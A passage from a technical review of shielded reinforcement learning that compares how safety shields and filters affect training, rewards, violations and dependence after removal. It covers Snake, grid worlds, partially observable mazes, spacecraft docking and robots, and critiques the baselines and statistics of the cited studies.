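The more cautious of the two agents earned slightly higher rewards during training with the informed shield at a risk threshold of 0.5 than with the shields at a threshold of 0.01. The stricter shields kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight chance of a collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

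The other agent's rewards encouraged it to attack, and the shield changed what it learned to do. Shielded agents focused less on collecting apples and more on cutting off their opponent. This tactic is risky for an unshielded snake, so the shield seems to have let the agent explore tactics that would otherwise have been too dangerous.

In the final test, the researchers ran each of these attacking agents for 1,000 games with a shield at a threshold of 0.01 to see how much of the advantage lasted.

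| Training | Average reward, shield on | Games won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 96.0 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 96.9 | 925 |

The agent trained without a shield did as well as the others as soon as it was given one. The shield raised rewards throughout training but did not produce a noticeably better policy by the end. Anyone who looked only at the training curves would therefore overestimate how much the shielded agents had learned.

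### A shield that starts without a model

All these shields rely on a model built before training. Waga and colleagues' dynamic shield is given the safety rules but no model of the environment. During training, an algorithm builds a model from the agent's actions and their results, merging situations that have led to the same outcomes. If an action caused a crash in one situation, the shield can block it in similar situations where the agent has not yet tried it.

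Merging situations too readily would block harmless actions, especially early on when there is little data. To avoid this, the algorithm merges two situations only if they share a long enough sequence of events, and the shield allows any action it has no evidence about. The agent therefore has to make some mistakes before the shield can help.

Waga and colleagues trained each agent 30 times on seven tasks, including versions of the water tank and the toy car. The table gives the average number of training episodes with a violation and the average return of the best policy from each run.

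| Task | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Return, no shield | Return, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 177 | 918.9 | 921.8 |
| Grid world with a second robot | 6,996 | 5,623 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 478 | −69.1 | −65.9 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 38 | −147.6 | −92.9 |
| Toy car | 6,403 | 5,662 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Pavement robot | 374 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Racing car | 180 | 42 | 375.5 | 622.1 |

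Violations fell in every task, but by very different amounts. In the taxi task, where the dangers are simple, such as driving into a barrier, the shield prevented almost all breakdowns. In the toy car task, it prevented only about one crash in nine, although a shield with a ready-made model had prevented every crash in the earlier experiments.

With the shield, the racing car earned much higher returns, but the grid-world and pavement robots earned lower ones. Waga and colleagues suggest that in those two tasks the shield blocked some useful actions because it wrongly treated them as similar to dangerous ones. Results varied widely between runs, so each of the three differences is only about two to two and a half times its standard error. The differences are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

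The shielded agents described earlier usually learned no faster, in episodes or steps, and took much more computing time. The toy car's run, for example, went from about 870 seconds to 10,090. The dynamic shield, which started without a model, reduced accidents but mostly did not bring the faster learning that the earlier studies had reported.

### A slippery cliff and a patrolling adversary

The most recent comparisons use MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 with their shielding software. They used PPO for the unshielded agents and PPO with action masking for the shielded ones. Each curve averages five runs.

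The first world is the slippery crossing beside lava, where the agent slides north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which in effect force the agent to keep a minimum distance from the lava. With either shield, the agent reached a high reward early and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent did reasonably well but kept falling in.

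In the second world, an adversary patrols a fixed route between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if the adversary catches it. It also loses 0.01 for every step. The shield had a threshold of 0, so it blocked every action that could lead to capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, its reward stayed low, and the number of captures rose steadily throughout training.

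According to Pranger and Könighofer, the second result occurs because the shielded agent only has to learn the way to the goal, while the unshielded agent must also learn to avoid the adversary.

The same reasoning suggests why the first world was easier. Lava stays where it is, so a cell that was dangerous in one episode is dangerous in the next, and the agent soon learns which ones to avoid. Its reward also tolerates some failure. An agent that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls in has an expected return of

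p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

before discounting, so one that falls in 10% of its episodes still averages 0.8. A moving adversary makes the same cell safe at one moment and fatal at the next. The agent must learn to time its moves, and the best move is sometimes to wait. Each step of waiting costs 0.01, with no visible benefit to an agent that has rarely or never reached the goal.

The shield in the second world was stricter than necessary because its model lets the adversary move in whatever way is worst for the agent, even though the real adversary follows a fixed route. The extra strictness did no harm, presumably because the world still contained a route to the goal that was safe against any adversary. In a narrower world, the same assumption might have made the shield block every route to the goal.

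Five runs are enough to establish the large gap between success and failure in the second world, but too few to show whether 0.01 or 0.001 is the better threshold in the first, where both shields worked well.

### How much of the gain is extra knowledge

Every shield in these comparisons except the dynamic shield had information that the unshielded agent lacked. MiniGridSafe generates the safety model from the environment's own definition, so the shield has the exact probability of slipping before the agent takes its first step. The PAC-MAN shield used earlier observations of the ghosts, which do not count towards the 300 training episodes. In Seaquest, the shield read the oxygen level and the submarine's depth directly from the simulator, while the agent worked from images of the screen.

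The comparisons therefore test both whether blocking dangerous actions makes exploration more useful and whether it helps to be told in advance what is dangerous. It would be surprising if being told did not help. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a model is the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable, since without a model there is no way to know which actions to block.

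A fairer baseline would give the unshielded agent the same information without blocking any actions. For example, the agent could receive the shield's risk estimate for each action as an extra input. If it then learned as quickly as the shielded agent, the shield's benefit would come from the information, while any remaining gap would be due to the blocking. None of these studies includes such a baseline.

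The dynamic shield comes closest to separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of blocking, and its results suggest that knowledge accounts for a good part of the gain in speed. The comparison is imperfect because a shield that learns its model during training is also less accurate. It prevents fewer failures and sometimes blocks useful actions, and either could slow the agent down. Protection also led the attacking Snake agents to a different style of play, which shows that blocking can have an effect of its own, but they did not win more games in the end.

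The objection matters less to an engineer who already has a good safety model and is deciding whether to use it, because that decision depends on the combined benefit. In the smallest worlds, however, planning is better than either kind of training. Given an exact model of a 9×9 grid and its rewards, ordinary planning software can compute the best safe route directly, without any learning.

Shielded learning makes more sense when the dangers are simple to describe but the rest of the task is not. The water tank is a small example, because its designers know how the water flows but not how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. PAC-MAN is a larger one. Its safety model was just small enough to analyse, but adding the dots would have made it about 10³⁸ times larger, far too large for any planner.

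## Partial observability, sparse rewards and removing the shield

One study did give an unshielded agent the shield's information without blocking its actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents in six grid worlds with partly hidden states. In one, the agent had to escape a maze without knowing which cell it was in. Rewards were also sparse, so an agent learned little about its progress until it finished the task or failed.

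### Tracking the possible states

When the state is hidden, a shield cannot look it up and has to work from the history of actions and observations. Carr and colleagues use a state estimator, which keeps a set B of all the states the agent could be in. After an action a and an observation z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : action a can lead from some state in B to s′, and z can occur in s′ }

Suppose an agent is in cell 1 or cell 2 of a corridor, and each move takes it forward by one or two cells. After one move it could be in cell 2, 3 or 4. If cell 4 contains a trap and the agent observes no trap, the estimator removes cell 4 and keeps cells 2 and 3.

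The estimator needs a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not of how probable they are. This makes the model much easier to build, since an engineer may know that a robot's wheels can slip without knowing how often they do.

The shield enforces a reach-avoid specification, which requires that the agent never enter certain bad states and eventually reach a goal state with probability 1. A set of possible states is "winning" if some policy meets both requirements from every state in it. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is winning. In the corridor, it would have blocked the move, because the agent might have landed in the trap.

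A shield that only avoids bad states could let the agent enter a dead end, where it is safe but can never reach the goal. The reach-avoid shield also keeps the agent out of dead ends. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will then reach the goal eventually, but the shield cannot make it head there, and there is no limit on how long this may take.

### Six domains and five algorithms

| Domain | Task | What is hidden | States |
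|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock, avoid dangerous ones | Which rocks are valuable | 331 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without crashing or running out of energy | Exact position and battery level | 270 |
| Evade | Reach a door while a faster robot gives chase | The robot, when it is out of view | 4,232 |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner without meeting patrols | Exact positions of the patrols | 5,976 |
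| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | The robot, when it is out of view | 4,705 |
| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps | The agent's own position | 37 |

Each shield took less than three minutes to compute. During training it worked as a pre-shield.

Carr and colleagues used five learning algorithms. Their main results are for REINFORCE, which updates its policy from complete episodes. They trained it for 5,000 episodes, and trained PPO, discrete soft actor-critic and two versions of deep Q-learning for 100,000 steps each. They mostly kept standard settings and did not tune each algorithm for each domain, so some of the unshielded agents might have done better with more tuning.

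Hidden state was a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers made the domains fully visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six, even without a shield. They also tried denser rewards, such as rewards for getting closer to the target. These sped up early learning but could reduce the final return, and they seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones in every version.

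### Separating the estimator from the shield

Carr and colleagues trained agents with and without the shield, and with and without the estimator's output as an extra input, to separate the benefit of the estimator from that of the shield.

The shield and the state estimator both helped, but the shield helped more. In the Obstacle environment, a shielded agent that received only the raw observations took about 2,000 episodes to learn the task, while one that also received the estimator's set of possible states learned quickly. The estimator alone did not make training safe, because it describes where the agent may be now, not what an action might lead to.

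In the most informative comparison, also in Obstacle, one unshielded agent received the observation, the set of possible states and the shield's list of allowed actions, but could still choose any action. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation. Blocking actions therefore had a large effect beyond that of the information the shield provides. But this is a single domain, and the unshielded agent had to learn by trial and error what the list meant. A larger input can also be harder to learn from.

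The agents' value estimates show why information about possible states was not enough. At one point in Obstacle, an agent trained with deep Q-learning could have been in either of two columns, and moving south risked a collision in one of them. The agent valued south at about 784, higher than any other direction. When it could only be in the dangerous column, its estimate for south fell to −456. It had learned that the move was bad there, but it still preferred the move when it was unsure of its position. It moved south twice and hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000. The shield blocks such a move as long as the dangerous column remains possible.

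### How blocking helps an agent find a sparse reward

In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, and about 95% of its episodes ended with a large negative reward. It therefore reached the exit in at most one episode in 20, or about once every 240 steps. A random agent with the shield could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shield therefore made reaching the exit at least 20 times as frequent per episode, but only about five times as frequent per step.

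These figures also show how much of the reward came from the shield alone. An agent receives 1,000 for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each step, so a random agent that gets out after 47 steps scores about 950 without learning anything. Training can add little to that score.

A reach-avoid shield keeps the agent out of dead ends as well as danger. Carr and colleagues describe a world with three regions. The first is harmless but never leads to the goal, the second always leads to it, and the third may lead there sooner but carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that picks at random enters the second region in only a third of its episodes, and if disasters are rare, it may take a long time to learn that the third region is worse. The shield leaves only the second region open, so every episode gives the agent useful experience.

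Agents can also get stuck without a shield. In Avoid, the goal pays 1,000, capture costs 1,000 and each step costs 1. The unshielded learner settled in a corner that the patrols could not reach and stayed there until the episode ended, for a return of about −100. The best possible return was +991. Staying put was a reasonable choice for an agent that had not yet learned to get past the patrols. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it beats staying in the corner only when

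991p − 1,000(1 − p) > −100

which requires a success rate above 45%. An agent that rarely attempts the crossing has little chance to become that good at it. Shields can cause stalling too, when they block the actions an agent needs to make progress, but here the stalling came from the penalty for failure.

In Intercept, shielded agents also learned faster with the algorithms that Carr and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so the gains were not limited to comparisons by episode. The two versions of deep Q-learning still struggled to reach the best policy, perhaps because they had too little data to use the estimator's output.

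### Where the shield made little difference or cost return

In Evade, a random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Even with the shield, the agent received no positive reward in most early episodes. After training, the shielded agent was only slightly better than the unshielded one.

Carr and colleagues give two reasons. First, the shield in Evade seldom blocked an important move, because the agent usually had another that was just as good or could scan the grid to locate its pursuer. Second, the moves the shield did block had only a small chance of causing a collision, so the unshielded agent could make them with little risk.

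In Refuel, the shield could reduce return. The rover has to go back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, and it may need several attempts to reach the goal. With episodes limited to about 13 steps, the shielded rover did not have enough time. The unshielded rover risked running out of energy and often reached the goal, although it broke the safety rule. The difference disappeared with longer episodes, so when a study uses short episodes, a lower return with the shield may be due to the time limit.

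The estimator can make a shield over-conservative because it treats a state with a probability of 0.0001 the same as one with a probability of 0.49. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested shields on trained controllers with unreliable perception. In a modified version of Obstacle, the shield of Carr and colleagues left the agent with no permitted action in about 98% of runs. A shield that also tracked probabilities did so in 52% of runs, but 16% of its runs ended in failure, compared with 1% or 2% for the shield of Carr and colleagues. The two shields performed about equally well in CartPole, a balancing task where each observation nearly reveals the state. Ignoring probabilities therefore harms performance much more when observations are uninformative.

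### Compositional shields for larger worlds

The number of sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. A world with 37 states has about 137 billion sets, although an agent can reach only a small fraction of them. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) addresses this growth by building several small shields instead of one large one.

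Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the world into regions, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each region's model also includes the states just outside its border, where the model stops.
2. Give each region a local goal. This is the real goal if the region contains it, and otherwise an exit to a region from which the agent can get there.
3. Compute a shield for each region. These computations can run in parallel.
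4. During training, allow an action only if the shields of all the regions where the agent might be allow it.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shield keeps the agent out of the bad states, but they give no equivalent proof that the agent will reach the goal.

| Domain | States | One shield | Compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10×10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
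| Obstacle, 20×20 | 401 | No result after 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Intercept, 10×10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16×16 | 49,235 | No result after 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The paper describes this as a two-orders-of-magnitude improvement in the size of world a shield can handle, but its table supports a smaller figure. In each domain, the largest world with a reported size is about 1.6 to 5 times as large as the largest that a single shield could handle. One still larger version of Evade had too many states for the researchers to count.

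Splitting the shield into smaller, compositional shields slowed learning slightly in small worlds. With a single shield, 90% of training runs succeeded, compared with 75% with compositional shields and 25% with none. After training, agents with either kind of shield succeeded 95% of the time, and unshielded agents 40%. The compositional shields prevented all violations but steered the agent towards the goal less effectively, probably because each covers only part of the route.

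In worlds too large for a single shield, agents with compositional shields did much better than unshielded agents. Starting some episodes inside the different regions, instead of at the normal starting points, reduced the training they needed from about 3,500 to about 2,000 episodes. This extra gain came from better starting points, not from blocking actions.

The paper's violation counts for unshielded agents are exactly the same as in the 2022 study, although it describes four domains and the earlier study had six. The counts probably come from the same data, so they do not independently confirm the earlier result.

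### Sudden and gradual removal

An engineer may want to remove a shield after training because it is too strict, or because a policy that runs on its own is easier to verify. Carr and colleagues tested removal by training agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switching it off at once (sudden removal) or applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 as training continued (gradual removal). The agents kept the state estimator throughout, so they still had information about where they might be when the shield no longer blocked their actions.

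| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
| Gradual removal | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

The counts are for REINFORCE only and are averages over the six domains. The caption labels them violations "per episode", but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes. The percentages here assume 5,000 episodes for both columns. The paper gives no breakdown by domain and no measure of spread, so one or two domains could account for most of the violations.

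The count for sudden removal also includes the first 1,000 episodes, when violations were impossible. If all 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, the failure rate after removal was about 47%, which is closer to the unshielded agent's 63% than it appears in the table. Even so, these agents earned more than agents that had never had a shield, since they had already found the reward and could return to it.

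Removing the shield suddenly leads to failures because the agent has never tried the blocked actions, so its preferences among them are largely accidental. Removing it gradually exposes the agent to these actions while most of its behaviour is still good, and each failure teaches it to avoid one of them. Agents whose shield was removed gradually earned about as much reward as agents that kept it.

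The count of 27 during learning partly reflects the schedule, because the shield was still preventing some violations as it faded. The count of 5 afterwards is better evidence, provided that p had reached 0 by then. The result is striking because these agents failed far less often than agents that had experienced thousands of failures. According to the abstract of the 2023 version, agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". This claim is nearly true of gradual removal but not of sudden removal, after which one episode in ten still ended in a violation.

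A schedule can also phase the shield in. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes a shield that learns what is dangerous during training. Agents earned more reward in the first 100 episodes when this shield took effect gradually than when it was fully active from the start. An untrained shield makes many mistakes, so it makes sense to give it little influence at first.

### Removal tests in other tasks

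Later tests of shield removal have mostly used penalties instead of a gradual schedule. In the two-player snake game, each attacking agent played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870. The agent trained with an ordinary shield won 698, and the two that also received a penalty for each blocked action won 741 and 776. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, not to the crash itself.

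This seems to contradict the results of Carr and colleagues, whose agents did better after their shield was suddenly removed than agents that had never had one. But the tests differ in two ways. The snakes had no further training after the shield was gone, while the grid-world agents had thousands of episodes to adapt. The unshielded snake had also learned its game well, while many of the unshielded grid-world agents had hardly learned their tasks. A period of shielded training is therefore most useful when an agent would otherwise rarely find the reward and can keep learning after the shield is gone.

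Penalties worked much better in *CBF-RL*, by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), who trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles. Their filter limited how fast the agent could approach an obstacle, and the limit fell as the agent got closer. The penalty grew with how far the agent's proposed action exceeded this limit and how much the filter corrected it. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

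| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The agent that trained with only the filter became so dependent on it, as spacecraft-docking agents also can, that without it the agent did worse than one that had never had any protection. Adding the penalty removed most of the dependence, but an agent trained with only the penalty did almost as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points is too small to credit to the filter. The filter more clearly helped during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When random disturbances were added to the agent's movement, the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, and the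 agent trained with only the penalty succeeded in 87.6%.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when commands directed it into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. A robot trained with neither tripped on those steps. The comparison does not show whether the filter was necessary, because the researchers did not test a robot trained with the penalty alone.

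*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) also penalises the agent for actions that the shield overrides, so that the final policy can run without the shield. The shielded agents in its experiments violated few or no constraints during training, and their policies reached high returns after the shield was removed. For a physical robot, this is an advantage over gradual removal, which teaches the agent through real failures. Carr and colleagues' agents needed only about 27 failures on average, but even that may be too many if each one destroys a robot.

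## An ablation study of 880 agents

A comparison can unintentionally favour a shield. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe trying to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found that the comparisons gave the safe method an easier problem than the ordinary method. When they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

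The introduction lists three faults in earlier studies. Researchers sometimes changed the starting positions for the safe agents only. Some let the simulation continue after an accident that no real machine would survive, so the unshielded agent, unlike the shielded one, also had to learn what to do after a crash. Some tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary one at its defaults. Many papers also reported only one training run, which makes it easy to pick a lucky one. The introduction does not name these studies or give figures for the replications, so readers cannot check how much of each improvement disappeared.

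The first fault also appears in other studies, such as the quadrotor study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. Its 2.5-fold gain in learning speed came partly from the filter and partly from safe starting states. When the researchers tested each change separately, the safe starts alone sped up learning considerably.

### Three tasks and four shields

An ablation study removes one component of a system at a time to see what each contributes. Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in 88 configurations with 10 random seeds each. A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so the spread across seeds shows how much results vary by chance. They then tested each final policy over 100 episodes, with the shield on and with it off.

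In the simplest task, the agent keeps a pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. One version of docking is two-dimensional and the other three-dimensional. The main safety rule in both is a speed limit that tightens as the craft gets closer:

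v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d

where v is the speed in metres per second and d the distance in metres. The limit is about 0.5 at 150 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. That last figure is slightly above the docking speed, so a craft can obey the rule all the way in and still crash.

The four shields combine two ways of intervening with two ways of judging safety. A simplex shield leaves the agent alone until its next action would take it out of the safe region, then hands control to a backup policy. A barrier-based shield makes smaller corrections, and starts earlier. It uses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and it requires

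dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may fall quickly far from the edge but only slowly near it. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 10 metres away may approach at 5 metres per second, and one 2 metres away at 1 metre per second. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the shield picks the one closest to the agent's choice.

Either kind can be explicit or implicit. An explicit shield uses a safe region that engineers defined in advance. An implicit one simulates the backup policy from the state the agent is about to enter and checks whether it stays safe. Hamilton and colleagues used only an implicit simplex shield in the pendulum task, where this simulation runs for up to 100 steps.

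One group of agents trained with no shield, a second with no shield but a penalty for violations, a third with only a shield, and a fourth with a shield and a penalty for interventions. A fifth group trained with a shield and recorded the shield's corrected actions instead of the agents' own choices.

### Why similar success rates gave very different returns

The clearest results are for PPO, an on-policy algorithm, in 2D docking with the explicit simplex shield. These results come from tests with the shield off.

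| Training | Success | Return | Steps per episode | Steps over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 47% | −19.6 | 261 | 132 |
| Penalty only | 68% | 1.7 | 759 | 1 |
| Shield only | 83% | −18.3 | 230 | 155 |
| Shield and penalty | 89% | 2.1 | 703 | 1 |
| Shield, corrected action recorded | 0% | −22.7 | 18 | 18 |

The agents trained with only a shield docked more often than those trained with only a penalty, yet their return was 20 points lower. Almost all of the difference comes from points deducted for speeding. Docking earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and each metre of progress earns 0.0125, which together gave the shield-only agents about 2 points. Each step over the speed limit loses at least 0.1 points, and these agents took 155 such steps.

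The shield-only agents learned to fly too fast, docking in a third of the time that the penalised agents took. Hamilton and colleagues included safety penalties in every test return, but in training they applied them only to the groups that trained with penalties. The discount factor also encouraged the agents trained without penalties to dock quickly. At 0.9886 per step, a reward 230 steps away is worth about 7% of its full value, and one 700 steps away about 0.03%.

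The fifth group failed completely, which fits the warning from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues that on-policy algorithms must record the action they proposed. Even on the pendulum, where every other group came close to the maximum return of 1,000, PPO agents that recorded corrected actions averaged 307 with the shield off and let the pendulum fall after about 65 steps.

Much of the increase in success from 68% to 89% when a shield was added to a penalty could be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new set of unshielded agents for the comparison with each shield. The four penalty-only groups in 2D docking all trained without a shield, so they should differ only by chance. With the shield off, they succeeded in 68%, 69%, 93% and 76% of tests, a range of 25 percentage points, compared with the 21-point increase.

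Pooling the four groups gives a steadier baseline of 76%. The same calculation for 3D docking gives 84%, compared with 93% for agents with the explicit simplex shield and a penalty. The shield therefore seems to add about 9 to 13 percentage points across the two tasks, but ten agents per group are too few to be confident even that it helps.

### Dependence on the shield

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly when the shield is removed. Their starkest example is in 2D docking, where PPO agents trained with the implicit simplex shield and without a penalty docked in 92% of tests when the shield was on and in 34% when it was off.

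That fall overstates how much the agents had learned to rely on the shield. Agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty fell from 73% to 27% in the same test, and both groups kept a little over a third of their success rate. This shield slows any craft that approaches too fast, so removing it hurts any agent that does so, however it was trained.

The penalised agents give better evidence of dependence. When tested with the shield off, those trained without this shield docked in 93% of tests and exceeded the speed limit in about one step per episode. Those trained with it docked in 46% and exceeded the limit in 148 steps per episode. The shield had kept them from speeding during training, and the penalty for each intervention was only 0.001. The penalties added up to about 0.1 per episode, which was small compared with the one point for docking, so the agents had little reason to slow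 down by themselves.

Agents did not always become dependent on the shield. Hamilton and colleagues say this depends on chance and varies with the random seed, citing the larger standard deviations in the affected groups. For success rates, those standard deviations contain no information about differences between seeds, because the standard deviation of a list of successes and failures follows from its average alone, and the published values match that formula exactly. The claim is plausible, but separate results for each of the ten agents could have tested it.

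They left the effect of the penalty's size for later work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues have since shown that it matters a great deal for their quadrotor. When they used their heaviest penalty on corrections, ten times the largest described earlier, the return was 202.3 without the filter and 202.4 with it, and results varied much less between runs. Gradually removing the shield, as Carr and colleagues tested, is another way to reduce the agent's dependence on it.

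Hamilton and colleagues found that agents became dependent on the shield more often with PPO than with SAC (soft actor-critic), the off-policy algorithm they used. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) shows that off-policy agents can also become dependent. The researchers trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using a barrier-based filter that prevented every collision during training. When they removed the filter, SAC agents reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

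They give two causes. The first is the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described, which leads SAC to overvalue unsafe proposals that the filter corrected. The second is that the filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the agent has no experience of the situations it will face without the filter.

Removing the first cause helped a lot. An algorithm that learned only from the actions the robots carried out collided in 8% of episodes. To address the second cause, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's output in each and trained the policy to imitate it. No robot had to enter those states. With this addition, neither algorithm had a collision in 300 test episodes without the filter. Most of the benefit came from the imitation, since a policy that only imitated the filter, with no reward, was just as safe and reached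 93.2% of its goals, against 93.4% for the full method.

The full method was less safe outside its training conditions. With 16 robots instead of three, it had collisions in 7% of episodes. Both algorithms collided in every episode if they had trained without the imitation step. Penalties worked much less well in crowds than in the single-robot tests by Yang and colleagues. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied Yang's penalty method to the same three robots and four obstacles, the robots collided in 44% of episodes and reached only 11% of goals. Every route through a crowd passes close to something, so the penalty discourages all of them.

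Training without the shield can also reduce performance if the shield will stay on permanently. In experiments for *FAITH* (2026), a method that learns a safety filter for complex robots, return fell when PPO did not train through the filter, because the policy had not adapted to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) aims for this adaptation by training and operating robots with the same filter, so they can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

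### Late switching and constant correction

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit simplex shield is the best one to train with. They argue that because a simplex shield intervenes only at the last moment, the agent makes more of its own choices and collects more varied experience, which improves its estimates of each state's value. A barrier-based shield keeps nudging the agent away from the edge of the safe region, which produces more near-duplicate data. In their learning curves, PPO agents with barrier-based shields started docking sooner, but those with simplex shields reached a high return in fewer steps.

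They did not measure how varied the data was, and their results suggest a different explanation. For PPO agents trained without a penalty, the second column of the table below shows whether each shield kept them within the speed limit. An agent can lose no more than about 3 points per episode for anything other than speeding, so a return of −10 or lower means the craft was speeding with the shield on.

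| Task and shield | Return, shield only, tested with shield on | Return, shield and penalty, tested with shield on | Return, shield and penalty, tested with shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | −22.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 2.0 | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| 2D, explicit barrier | −18.8 | 1.8 | −15.3 |
| 2D, implicit barrier | −17.5 | 2.0 | −15.9 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | −24.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
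| 3D, implicit simplex | −33.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3D, explicit barrier | −35.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3D, implicit barrier | −10.5 | −10.5 | −24.5 |

Only one of the eight shields enforced the speed limit on these agents. The other three simplex shields let them speed, and these are the same three whose penalised agents flew well without a shield. This is probably because an agent that sped under one of these three shields still received the full penalty of at least 0.1 per step, and so learned to obey the limit. Under the one simplex shield that worked, the agent received a penalty of 0.001 per intervention and learned to rely on the shield. If so, the explicit simplex shield produced agents that could fly without it partly because it failed to enforce the speed limit.

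The same account fits the 2D barrier-based shields less well. They restrained only the penalised agents, making about 200 small corrections per episode, for which the agents lost a total of 0.2 points. Those agents were speeding in more than 150 steps once the shield was off. Small, lightly penalised corrections may encourage dependence on the shield whether or not they also make the data less varied.

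The last row reflects a fault in the shield rather than in what the agents learned. The implicit barrier-based shield intervened at every step in 3D docking, so none of the agents' own actions reached the spacecraft. As a result, three differently trained groups of PPO agents had the same average return to four decimal places. Penalty-only agents docked in 80% of tests without the shield and 3% with it. Hamilton and colleagues count this condition as evidence that implicit shields are less effective for training, but it is better evidence that engineers should test a shield with a competent agent before using it to train a new one.

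### Whether PPO gains more than SAC

According to Hamilton and colleagues, PPO benefits more from a shield than SAC does because it relies on its current policy to choose actions. If the shield steers that policy towards success, PPO collects experience of successful behaviour and builds on it. SAC places extra value on actions it has not tried. Near the edge of the safe region, the shield blocks the actions SAC is trying to explore, and the agent has trouble interpreting the results unless a penalty marks the interventions.

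The docking tasks cannot test this explanation because SAC hardly learned to dock. Its best group succeeded in 11% of tests and most groups in less than 5%, with or without a shield. Hamilton and colleagues note that the tasks' designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind. Another possible cause is that the published settings give SAC's value network an output unit that cannot produce negative numbers. If the listing is accurate, SAC could not predict the negative returns that bad docking attempts earn. The same fault would do little harm on the pendulum, where most rewards are positive and SAC did well.

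SAC's failure to dock also undermines the finding that it became dependent on the shield less often, since an agent that never docks cannot lose that ability when the shield is removed. Its returns still collapsed in 2D docking with the implicit simplex shield, where SAC agents trained with the shield alone fell from 0.5 with it on to −49 with it off.

The comparison therefore depends on the pendulum. There, the shield sped up learning for PPO and slowed it for SAC unless SAC also received a penalty, but without a shield both algorithms still ended near the maximum return. Their settings also differed. PPO's discount factor was 0, so it considered only the immediate reward. This makes it hard to attribute the difference between the two algorithms to how they explore.

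Later results do not support a general rule. SAC with a filter matched or beat plain SAC in both tasks that Oh and colleagues tested. PPO learned slightly more slowly with the budget-based shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues than without it. Markgraf and colleagues trained an off-policy algorithm, TD3, and an on-policy one, A2C, with the same projection safeguard on four tasks. When they treated the safeguard as part of the environment, TD3 converged without difficulty, but A2C performed very badly on the pendulum task until they penalised the safeguard's corrections.

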